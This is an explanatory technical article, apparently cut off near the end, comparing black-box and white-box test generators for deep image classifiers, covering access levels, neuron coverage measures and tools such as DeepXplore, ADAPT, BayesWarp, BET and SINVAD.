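# Black-box and white-box testing of deep image classifiers: how to compare them fairly and what the comparisons show

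## What test generators do and what they may see of the classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the numerals 0 to 9 for handwritten digits. Deep image classifiers do this with a neural network, whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A test generator is a program that makes new pictures to find ones the classifier gets wrong. White-box generators use information from inside the network to guide their search. Black-box generators submit pictures and see only the classifier's answers. Researchers disagree about which kind works better. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) argues that black-box methods often miss faults even after many tests, and that researchers developed white-box methods to do better. *BET* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reports that its black-box tool found more errors than four white-box tools.

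A handwritten 4 from MNIST, a public collection of digit images that much of this literature uses, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's activations, until the last layer produces ten numbers, one for each digit. A final step called softmax rescales these into class scores that add up to 1. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, write the classifier as two functions of an image *i*: N_p(*i*), the list of scores, and N_c(*i*), the class with the highest score. For a clear 4, the score for "4" is close to 1. For a 4 whose upper arms nearly meet, the scores might be 0.55 for "4" and 0.43 for "9", and the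 predicted label would still be 4.

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set of labelled images that played no part in training. A classifier with 99% accuracy gets about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong. That error rate predicts performance fairly well on further digits from the same source, but poorly on anything else. There are about 10^1888 possible images the size of an MNIST digit, and although nearly all of them look like static, the legible digits among them vastly outnumber any test set. A test set split at random from the same collection as the training data also has the same gaps as that collection. In *DeepXplore*, the first white-box test generator, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) imagine a network that tells faces from cars but misclassifies faces with red noses. Ordinary testing would miss the fault, because pictures of clowns are rare. They also describe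 a real self-driving network that steered correctly at a bend but steered into the guardrail when given a slightly darker version of the same picture.

High accuracy gives little protection against a program that searches for errors. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) tests three MNIST classifiers with accuracies of 99.0%, 99.2% and 99.1%. The paper's tool, AdvGAN, could change any pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, a generous allowance. Without access to the classifiers' internals, it succeeded in 93.4%, 90.1% and 94.0% of attempts, respectively.

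### Seeds and the oracle problem

Most generators start from a seed, an existing image that the classifier labels correctly. The generator alters the seed, submits the new image and records an error if the predicted label changes. But nobody has labelled the new image, so there is no known right answer to check the prediction against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe how tools usually handle it. They make only small changes and give the new image the seed's label.

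When a test generator alters an image of a digit, the seed's label may no longer fit. Kang and colleagues searched for images that stayed as similar as possible to a seed while the predicted class changed. One of the images they found could pass for either a 4 or a 9. If the seed was a 4 and the classifier outputs 9, the tool counts an error, though many people might have given the same answer. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) separates three outcomes among digit images that provoke a misclassification: the image still shows the seed's digit, it shows a different digit, or it shows no recognisable digit. The seed's label proves the classifier wrong only in the first case.

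Tools also differ in what they compare the new prediction with. Wang and colleagues use the seed's true label. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026), which introduces a black-box tool called LATTE, uses the classifier's own prediction for the seed, as does *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020). The two rules agree when the classifier got the seed right. But if it misread a 4 as a 9 and the generator's change makes it output 4, the second rule counts a failure even though the classifier is now correct. The LATTE paper therefore treats such changes as signs of instability rather than definite errors. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by choosing only seeds that the classifier got right, 1,000 from each dataset.

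### The ladder of access

What a test generator can do depends heavily on what it can read from the classifier for each image. We can divide this access into four levels, from least to most.

| What the generator can read | For one MNIST digit | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | One class | Black-box (decision-based, or hard-label) |
| Class scores | Ten numbers that add up to 1 | Black-box (score-based) |
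| Neuron activations | One number per neuron | White-box, sometimes grey-box |
| Weights and gradients | 784 numbers per gradient, one for each pixel | White-box |

*GuidedRay* (2026) defines the lowest level of access strictly. Each query returns only the top label, and the architecture, weights, gradients, scores and training data stay hidden. At this level, a change that cuts the score for "4" from 0.99 to 0.60 looks the same as a change that does nothing, because the label is 4 both times. Label-only methods therefore usually begin with an image that already gets the wrong label and then shrink its difference from the original, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) explains.

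With scores, a generator can measure partial progress. It can try a random change, keep it if the score for "4" falls, and discard it otherwise. It can also use scores to estimate the gradient, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes. The gradient is a list of how fast a chosen output would change as each pixel became slightly brighter. A tool that has the weights can compute all 784 values for a digit in one backward pass through the network. Without the weights, the simplest method is to alter one pixel value at a time, which takes 784 extra queries for a digit and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Practical estimators use fewer queries but are less accurate. For gradients at least, much of the difference between white-box and black-box access is therefore in how many passes through the network each needs.

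The classifier's ordinary output does not include activations, which show which parts of the network an image exercises. Testers use them to calculate neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests has switched on. On their own, activations do not show which pixels to change. A tester may also receive activations without weights or gradients. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calls this grey-box access and finds that 73.4% of the coverage measures it surveys fall into this category, while 13.9% need full white-box access. Much of what other authors call white-box testing therefore needs less than full access to the network.

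Owners have ordinary reasons to withhold fuller access to a classifier. Wang and colleagues mention that an outside tester might leak the model, and that a developer who wants to compare several companies' networks can see inside only its own.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe access to the classifier and tend to obscure whether a tool also needs training data. Many black-box tools depend on a generative model, a second network that learns from examples to produce plausible images. For their MNIST experiments, Kang and colleagues trained theirs on all 60,000 training and validation images. LATTE also needs a trained generative model, and it steers each seed towards sample images from other classes. A tester without the original training set could collect other digits, but Riccio and Tonella point out that the quality of the generated images depends strictly on the training set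 and the generative model. Xiao and colleagues were stricter in their black-box experiments and used only images that the target classifier had not trained on. If one tool learns from 60,000 images and another gets only a handful of seeds, a comparison between them reflects the difference in data as well as any difference in access to the classifier.

### One tool, several labels

Published tables often give each tool a single access label. These labels are unreliable.

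SINVAD, the tool of Kang and colleagues, is the clearest case of a test generator that is hard to classify as black-box or white-box. Riccio and Tonella list it as both. Mzoughi and colleagues list it as black-box, but the same row of their table gives its strategy as a generative model "with Neuron Coverage", which would require activations. The labels are inconsistent because SINVAD uses three different levels of access to the classifier, depending on the experiment. In one experiment, the search aims for a chosen level of "surprise", which Kang and colleagues compute from activations in the network's second-to-last layer. In another, it uses only the predicted label: an image whose label has not changed gets an infinite penalty, and any other image gets a penalty equal to its distance from the seed. When Kang and colleagues compare two networks, the search also uses class scores.

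Mzoughi and colleagues list AdvGAN as black-box, but Xiao and colleagues describe two versions, and only the second is black-box. In the first, a generator network learns to produce misleading changes, and its training objective includes the target classifier's own loss on the altered image. Training therefore needs the target network, including its gradients. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the trained generator can alter new images without the target. The second version trains a copy of the target from the target's outputs and then attacks the copy. The copy has to keep training on the target's outputs for newly generated images. On the first MNIST classifier, doing so raised the success rate from 30.7% to the 93.4% reported above. A table that says only "black-box" does not distinguish the two versions, and results from the first are not evidence of what a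 tester can do without internal access.

Other labels depend on which part of a tool an author is describing. Mzoughi and colleagues call DeepHunter white-box because neuron coverage guides it. Guo and colleagues class its way of altering images as black-box, since DeepHunter blurs, rotates or brightens images without using the network and uses coverage only to choose which images to alter and which to keep. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, present BayesWarp as a white-box tool. It uses a map of influential pixels to decide where to make changes, but the objective that guides the changes contains only class scores. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* classes adversarial examples as black-box testing, although the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making them, computes its changes directly from the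 gradient.

The safer course is to ignore the label and ask what the tool read during a particular experiment, including any training that came first.

### Testing, attack and what counts as a failure

Test generators borrow heavily from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to deceive a classifier. An attacker needs only one image that works, but a tester wants many different faults, preferably repairable ones. The papers on LATTE and BayesWarp both distinguish attacks, which maximise success under an explicit limit on the change, from testing, which looks for varied failures.

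This difference affects when a tool stops. BET continues after its first success until it has used up its query budget, moving from one wrong label to the next. The black-box study of 2020 recorded only the first failing image that DeepXplore and another white-box tool, DLFuzz, produced from each seed, because it measured only whether an attack had succeeded. That is reasonable for judging attacks, but it discards much of what a tester would want. However, Pei and colleagues warn that a search that only maximises misbehaviour may keep finding the same root cause in different forms.

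Some misclassified images matter more than others. Riccio and Tonella consider tools that edit pixels directly more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, which checks that a system does its job in normal use. Cameras seldom corrupt images this way unless they malfunction.

Test generators commonly identify failures in one of two ways. Single-model testing examines one classifier *C* and counts a generated image *x* as a failure if *C*(*x*) differs from the expected label. Differential testing gives the same image to two classifiers with the same task and counts a failure if *C*₁(*x*) ≠ *C*₂(*x*). DeepXplore uses differential testing and can start from unlabelled seeds because it compares the networks' outputs with each other. If one network outputs 4 and the other 9, at least one is wrong, provided the image shows one clear digit. The test does not show which, and it misses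 any error that both networks share. If the shape is halfway between a 4 and a 9, the disagreement may not indicate an error.

This choice is independent of access. *DiffGAN* (2024) lists DiffChaser and DFlare as black-box differential tools and DeepXplore as a white-box one. Papers also classify the same tool differently. The 2020 study calls DLFuzz differential, while Wang and colleagues describe it as a single-model tool. The distinction affects the counts because disagreements between networks and departures from a known label are different quantities.

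A comparison of white-box and black-box generators has to establish which kind, for the same effort, finds more faults that matter, so a raw total of failing images is not enough.

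## How white-box generators search for errors

Training uses gradients to adjust a classifier's weights. A white-box test generator does much the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. The main designs differ in what these adjustments are meant to increase. Early designs were meant both to cause a wrong prediction and to activate neurons that earlier tests had not activated.

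### DeepXplore's joint objective

The second aim comes from ordinary software testing, where developers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Pei and colleagues found this useless for neural networks. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in every network they tried, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. A network runs the same code for every image, and what it has learned is in its weights. They therefore proposed neuron coverage. For a set of test images *T* and a network with neurons *N*:

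NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

Here out(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on image *x*, and *t* is a threshold that the tester sets. If five of eight neurons each pass the threshold on at least one image, coverage is 62.5%. The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper requires a neuron to pass the threshold on every image, but the paper's experiments and the definition in *RobOT* (2021) require only one image.

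Pei and colleagues supported coverage as a measure by comparing pairs of digit images. Each image activated about 84 of 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. If different neurons respond to different features, coverage should indicate how many features the tests have exercised.

DeepXplore starts from an image that several networks all assign to class *c*. It picks one network *F*ⱼ at random, along with a neuron *n* that no test has yet activated, and tries to increase:

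obj(*x*) = Σ_{k≠j} *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*)

The first term keeps the other networks confident in class *c*. The second lowers the chosen network's score for *c*, and the third raises the neuron's activation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. At each step, DeepXplore computes the gradient of this sum, restricts it so that the result resembles something a camera might record, and adds a multiple of it to the image. The allowed changes include different lighting, a rectangle blocking part of the view and specks of dirt on the lens. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the image and moves to the next seed.

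### One gradient step on a toy network

A toy classifier shows how the two aims can conflict. Its images have two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and it has three neurons:

- *a* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, the score for class A
- *b* = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁, the score for class B
- *h* = 2*x*₁ − 0.62, which affects neither score

The seed has pixel values 0.60 and 0.50, so *a* = 0.70, *b* = 0.40 and *h* = 0.58. The label is A. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first neuron counts as covered.

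To provoke an error, a generator can increase *b* − *a*, which equals 3*x*₂ − 3*x*₁. The gradient is (−3, 3), so the generator should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. With a step size of 0.02, it changes the pixels by −0.06 and +0.06.

Now suppose the generator also adds 2*h* to the objective to activate the third neuron. The gradient of 2*h* is (4, 0), so the joint gradient is (1, 3). The same step size now changes the pixels by +0.02 and +0.06.

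| Image | Pixels | *a* | *b* | *h* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | A |
| After a step towards an error only | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | B |
| After a joint step | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.62 | A |

The first step finds an error but covers no new neuron, while the joint step covers the third neuron but finds no error. With other numbers, a single step could find an error and cover a new neuron.

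### Four later coverage and neuron-based designs

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for several networks by comparing one classifier's labels before and after a change to the image. Its objective adds up the scores of the four classes ranked just below the original class, subtracts the original class's score, and adds the weighted activations of ten selected neurons. DLFuzz also borrows from fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs and builds on the interesting ones. If a changed image raises coverage and stays close to the original image, it becomes a new starting point.

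The DLFuzz paper reports that DLFuzz found, on average, 338.59% more failing images than DeepXplore. On LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, DLFuzz found 47 and DeepXplore found 20. Both tools started from 20 images, and DeepXplore moves on from a starting image once it finds one failure, so it could not have found more than 20 in one pass. At least part of the reported advantage therefore comes from this stopping rule.

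*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuzzing tool that doesn't use gradients. It repeatedly picks a batch of images, alters them at random and runs the classifier on the results. The tool saves any image that fails. If the remaining images together raise coverage, it adds them to the pool for further changes. It can rotate, shift, scale or shear an image only once, because repeated distortions might make the image unrecognisable, but it can change brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly within a limit.

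Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, look for neurons that may be responsible for errors. They first run the classifier on labelled images and count how often each neuron is active or inactive when the prediction is right or wrong. A formula borrowed from software debugging then gives each neuron a suspiciousness score. One of the three they tried, called Ochiai, is:

suspiciousness = *AF* / √((*AF* + *NF*) × (*AF* + *AS*))

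*AF* counts wrong predictions with the neuron active, *NF* wrong predictions with it inactive, and *AS* correct predictions with it active. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors, and a neuron is active for 40 of them and for 60 correct predictions. The neuron scores 40/√(50 × 100), or 0.57. A neuron active for the same 40 errors but for 960 correct predictions scores only 0.18. DeepFault averages the gradients of the most suspicious neurons and uses the result to change correctly classified images so that they activate those neurons more strongly. The objective has no term for a wrong prediction, but Eniser and colleagues expect errors to follow if these neurons are poorly trained.

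*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, a tool that learns which neurons to target as it runs. ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in the last quarter of the layers or has never been active. A strategy assigns a weight to each feature. ADAPT adds up the weights of the features a neuron has and targets the ten neurons with the highest totals. After trying 100 strategies, it selects those that covered the most neurons, mixes their weights, adds a little noise and tries the resulting strategies. ADAPT therefore learns to increase coverage and finds errors as a by-product.

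On LeNet-5, another digit classifier, ADAPT nevertheless produced an average of 3,974.5 failing images per seed in ten minutes, compared with 225.3 when the tool selected neurons at random and 39.0 when it used DeepXplore's rule of choosing inactive neurons. These figures compare rules for choosing neurons rather than the original tools, because Lee and colleagues put all the rules into one general algorithm. That algorithm has no term for wrong predictions, so it leaves out half of DeepXplore's objective.

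### BayesWarp, a white-box design without a coverage goal

BayesWarp uses a map of influential pixels, called a saliency map, instead of rewarding neuron activation as these tools do. Duan and colleagues tried three standard ways of computing the map, all of which use gradients. The tool keeps the most influential 10% of pixels, draws boxes around clusters of them and merges boxes that overlap or are close together. The boxes can cover at most 60% of the image.

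The tool then divides this region into a coarse grid and adds one adjustable amount of brightness to each cell, blending smoothly between cells. For MNIST the grid has a single cell, so the search has one number to set instead of 784, apart from the random noise that BayesWarp adds when progress stalls. The grid has 2 × 2 cells for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4 × 4 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

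BayesWarp chooses the values by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to give each untried change a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. At each step it draws 32 candidates and tries the one with the highest μ + σ, so it sometimes tries a change because little is known about it. The search works through the wrong classes in turn, starting with the one that has the highest score, and continues after finding its first failure.

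The quantity it tries to increase is:

*f* = λ · *p*_target − (1 − λ) · *p*_original, where λ = *p*_target / (*p*_target + *p*_original)

BayesWarp searches for images that increase the difference between two class scores, *p*_target − *p*_original. Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the original class to promoting the target, but substituting λ into the first formula gives (*p*_target² − *p*_original²) / (*p*_target + *p*_original), which simplifies to that difference. Only the saliency map therefore requires access to the network's internals.

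The experiments used six networks, with 100 correctly classified training images per dataset as seeds and a budget of 10,000 changes per seed. A changed image counted as a failure if the network's predicted label differed from its prediction for the seed. The baselines were ADAPT, SUNTest, which also looks for suspicious neurons, and NSGen, which explores patterns of neuron activation. Each baseline ran on two of the three datasets. Some needed modification to work on a new network, so Duan and colleagues ran them in their original settings and call the results "reference comparisons".

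All three versions of BayesWarp found more failures than the baselines on every network, with lower neuron coverage each time. On LeNet-5, the version using the SmoothGrad saliency method found 3,828.9 failures with 59.5% coverage, while ADAPT found 1,544.1 with 73.8%. On VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, the same version found 5,754.1 failures with 41.9% coverage, while ADAPT found 3,937.3 with 52.6%. BayesWarp's failing images also stayed closer to their seeds. An image-comparison model rated 71.3% of them highly similar, compared with 32.4% for ADAPT.

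Duan and colleagues also removed parts of the tool one at a time. Without its saliency map, the tool changed the whole image and found 40% to 53% fewer failures. This version needs no access to the classifier's internals, and it still found more failures than ADAPT on LeNet-5 (2,088.4), though fewer on VGG-19 (2,685.3).

Replacing Bayesian optimisation with random changes appeared to reduce the number of failures found by far more, to only 5% of the full tool's count. But on each of the six networks, the reported number is 5.0% of the full tool's count, correct to the last printed digit. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, and the paper's discussion of these results does not explain the match. Until someone repeats this test, its results deserve little weight.

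### Does higher coverage find more faults?

BayesWarp differs in many ways from the generators it was compared with, so its results do not isolate the effect of coverage. Pei and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching DeepXplore's coverage term on and off in three experiments, each with 2,000 MNIST seeds. With the term on, coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. They considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed. A greater distance shows that the images changed more, which does not necessarily mean that they revealed different faults.

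Xie and colleagues tested six definitions of coverage as guides for DeepHunter on seven networks, running it for 24 hours with each definition on each network. Most of the definitions belong to a family that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes as more fine-grained than the original definition.

| Coverage measure | What counts as covered | Average coverage, before and after | Failing images, all networks |
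|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron that passes the threshold | 28.3% → 33.9% | 19,500 |
| *k*-multisection | Each section of a neuron's output range | 28.8% → 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | Outputs beyond either end of the usual range | 0.4% → 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | Outputs above the usual range | 0.2% → 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-*k* | A neuron among the *k* most active in its layer | 41.4% → 45.6% | 49,500 |
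| Bottom-*k* | A neuron among the *k* least active in its layer | 28.2% → 32.2% | 54,200 |

The percentages are on different scales, but they give little sign that raising coverage further finds more errors. The measure with by far the largest rise found the second-fewest failing images. Plain neuron coverage found the fewest, and on one network, ResNet-20, it found none. After 24 batches nothing raised coverage further, so DeepHunter stopped adding images to its pool and could no longer build up changes over several rounds. The table has no run without coverage guidance, so it does not show whether any of the six measures was better than no guidance.

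The best evidence for coverage is Lee and colleagues' finding that it correlated strongly with the number of different wrong labels, but not with the number of failing images. On VGG-19, with top-*k* coverage as the goal, one of DLFuzz's rules for choosing neurons produced 5,091.5 failing images per seed, but only six different combinations of seed and wrong label across all ten seeds. ADAPT produced fewer failing images, 3,322.7 per seed, but 300 combinations in total.

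In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that neural networks differ too fundamentally from programs written by people for the comparison with code coverage to hold, an objection that *Graph-Based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engine* (2020) recounts. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) gives more specific reasons. Activating a neuron does not fully exercise the logic that the network has learned, and a more diverse set of images does not always raise coverage. Adversarial images also break the common testing assumption that inputs which exercise the same part of a program will pass or fail together.

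According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage could make images less natural and could even coincide with lower fault detection. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) makes the stronger claim that this work refuted the use of neuron coverage.

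### The dispute over newer coverage measures

Defenders of coverage responded by designing better measures. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage by following paths of neurons through the network. For test sets of 500 images, its measures were generally higher when predictions were spread more evenly over the classes, but for sets of 100, some correlations were negative. Like ADAPT's results, these results link coverage more to varied predictions than to faults.

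Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, in 2023. They objected that thresholds throw away information and that older measures treat neurons as if they were independent. NLC instead measures how the activations in each layer vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons:

NLC_layer = (1 / *m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

The covariance cov(*i*, *j*) is large and positive when the outputs of neurons *i* and *j* tend to rise and fall together, and large and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. NLC adds up the results for all layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed older measures at judging test sets and at guiding changes to images.

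Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a proper coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any image that lowers the total, but this makes the result depend on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers have little effect on it.

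Their broader objection is that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set made up only of unusual cases might find many faults while exercising little of the network's normal behaviour. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction, and NLC was the only measure that gave that order. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption with 101 deliberately damaged classifiers. The ordinary images detected 44 of them and the altered images 46. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumed order does not always hold.

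Despite this criticism, Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for guiding a test generator. They call the part of the original study that used it this way "properly-designed".

### Choosing white-box tools for a comparison

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, gradients mattered more than coverage feedback. TensorFuzz, which uses coverage but no gradients, made about 90,000 changes per seed on LeNet-5 and found no errors. Following the gradients of randomly chosen neurons produced more than 200 failing images per seed with fewer than half as many changes. All the tools had to keep their changes small, however, and DeepHunter shows that random changes can find many errors when the limits are looser.

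A comparison that uses only DeepXplore, DLFuzz or ADAPT to represent white-box testing would probably understate what internal access can do, because DeepXplore and DLFuzz use part of each step to activate neurons and ADAPT uses all of it. A stronger white-box method would apply the gradient directly to the difference between class scores, like the error-only step in the toy example, or use it to narrow the search, as BayesWarp does. ADAPT is still worth including when the aim is to produce many different wrong labels.

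## How black-box generators search for errors

Black-box generators cannot use gradients to calculate which pixels to change, so they choose among the enormous number of possible images in one of three main ways. Some try small pixel changes and use the classifier's outputs to decide which to keep. Others search among the images that a generative model can produce. A few represent the image's content as adjustable parts, such as the curves that form a digit, and alter those parts.

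### Searching among pixels

TensorFuzz, which Wang and colleagues call the first black-box tool for testing a single classifier, adds random noise to images. It measures coverage from the classifier's outputs and keeps images whose outputs are new, then adds more noise to them. It doesn't use the outputs to choose which pixels to change, which may explain why it found no errors in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

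DiffChaser looks for images on which a network and a compressed copy of it disagree. Developers compress networks, for example by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32, so that they can run on phones. DiffChaser uses a genetic algorithm, which alters and combines a population of images and carries the most promising ones into the next round. Wang and colleagues consider both tools wasteful because they need so many queries.

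Their own tool, BET, reads class scores and tests patches of pixels instead of random noise. The reason lies in how convolutional networks, the usual type for images, process a picture. The first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. If a tester adds δᵢ to the pixel under weight *w*ᵢ, the kernel's output changes by the sum of the products *w*ᵢδᵢ. Suppose that every pixel goes up or down by the same amount ε. Then:

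|Σ *w*ᵢδᵢ| ≤ Σ |*w*ᵢ| · |δᵢ| = ε · Σ |*w*ᵢ|

The change reaches this maximum when every δᵢ has the same sign as its weight, or every δᵢ has the opposite sign. So where neighbouring weights share a sign, the most effective changes to their pixels also share a sign.

If a kernel has the rows (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.5, −0.3), and ε is 0.05, the top two rows form a positive zone and the bottom row forms a negative one.

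| Change to the nine pixels | Size of the change in output |
|---|---|
| Top two rows brighter, bottom row darker | 0.110 |
| Top two rows brighter, bottom row unchanged | 0.055 |
| Random signs (root mean square) | 0.042 |
| Alternating signs, as on a chessboard | 0.010 |
| All nine pixels brighter | 0 |

A patch that matches one zone does better than typical noise, but a patch that covers both zones does nothing, because their effects cancel out.

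The inequality applies to one kernel at one position. When this kernel moves down one pixel, the best pattern in the table changes its output by only 0.025, because each pixel is now under a different weight. A real first layer also has many kernels with different zones. Wang and colleagues point out that any kernel can be split into same-signed zones, but each zone could be a single weight, and patches help only if the zones are larger. They also assume that a bigger change in the first layer makes a wrong label more likely, although later layers could cancel that change. The argument is a good reason to try patches, but it does not prove that they work best.

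### How BET uses its queries

BET cannot see the kernels, so it looks for useful patches by trial and error:

1. It chooses a target label, starting with the wrong class that has the highest score, and tries to raise that score.
2. It divides the image into large slices, each with 1,024 values for ImageNet photographs. It tries both square and line-shaped slices and prefers the shape for which the target's gain is larger relative to the top class's loss.
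3. It changes one slice and submits the image. If the target's score rises, this image becomes the new best image, and the neighbouring slices move to the front of the queue. Otherwise the search continues from the previous best image.
4. After trying every slice, it divides them into smaller ones and repeats the process, eventually changing single values.
5. When the target's share of the queries runs out, it returns to the seed and moves on to the next label.

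BET saves every failing image it finds during its search, including those that do not become the best image, so successive errors can differ in only one slice.

The query budget limits how finely the search can divide an image. In the ImageNet experiments, BET had 30,000 queries per seed and 50 target labels, or 600 queries per label. Each photograph has 150,528 colour values, which make 147 slices of 1,024 values. If each round halves the slices, as in the paper's example, the first two rounds take 441 queries. The third needs 588 more, so the 600 queries for a label run out during that round, when each slice still contains 256 values.

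BET allows each value only two changes, +ε or −ε from the seed, which reduces the number of possible images from 256^*N* to 2^*N* for *N* values. The first time BET changes a value, it picks one of the two at random, and after that it switches the value to the other. The paper describes the random choice as separate for each value, but this would fill a new slice with a speckled mix of +ε and −ε instead of a patch with a single sign. The pseudocode is unclear about whether the tool does this or makes one choice per slice.

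Keeping one best image and trying one change at a time saves queries, but the search can stall if no change to a single slice improves the score. Wang and colleagues adapted this rule from stochastic greedy search, which samples several changes per round and has a proven guarantee for functions with diminishing returns. They do not show that class scores have diminishing returns, so the support for the rule is experimental. On all six networks, trying 5 to 25 changes per round found fewer errors than trying one.

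For differential testing, BET adds a second term to its objective, the difference between the scores that the networks give the original class.

BET's images stay close to their seeds. In the experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. BET can therefore expose sensitivity to faint patterns, but it cannot tilt a digit, move an object or replace a background. A classifier that fails on steeply slanted 4s could pass every BET test that starts from an upright 4.

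### Encoders, latent spaces and decoders

Generative models make larger changes possible. One common type, the autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder that turns a latent vector back into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its training images accurately. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, also learns to spread its latent vectors in a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that vectors between those of the training images usually decode to plausible images too.

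*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a VAE that reduces each handwritten digit to two numbers, so the latent space can be plotted on a page. Digits of the same class form clusters, and the clusters for 4 and 9 overlap. A point from the overlap may decode to a shape that resembles both digits.

Their own tool searches a latent space for images that make the classifier uncertain, while staying near the centre of the distribution because unlikely points tend to decode to unrealistic images. In two dimensions, the point (1, 1) is about 3,000 times as likely as (3, 3). The tool measures uncertainty by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the prediction varies, which a tester who receives only outputs could not do.

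The other common type of generative model is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic.

### Latent search with feedback from the classifier

SINVAD represents each MNIST digit with 400 latent numbers instead of 784 pixels. To find images near a class boundary, it encodes a seed image, makes a population of noisy copies of the encoding and decodes them into images for the classifier to label. It keeps the copies that get a new label and stay close to the seed in latent space, then combines them, adds a little noise and repeats.

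Kang and colleagues checked whether their generated digits were near a decision boundary by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the class scores varied. The scores varied about five times as much for the generated digits as for ordinary test images (0.75 compared with 0.14 on their measure).

This search uses only the predicted label, so it can't measure progress until the label changes. The search often failed when Kang and colleagues targeted a particular wrong label. They used the success rate of these targeted searches to find pairs of classes that the classifier might confuse. When they deliberately mixed up the training labels for 0 and 1, the success rate for searches between those two classes rose sooner than the error rate on the test set.

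Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) present in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, uses class scores to choose a direction. It relies on StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent vector has several layers. In one version, the first three layers mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Mimicry generates an image of the chosen class and finds the class with the second-highest score. It then generates a latent vector for that rival class and blends the two vectors, with a separate weight for each layer. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce:

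|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

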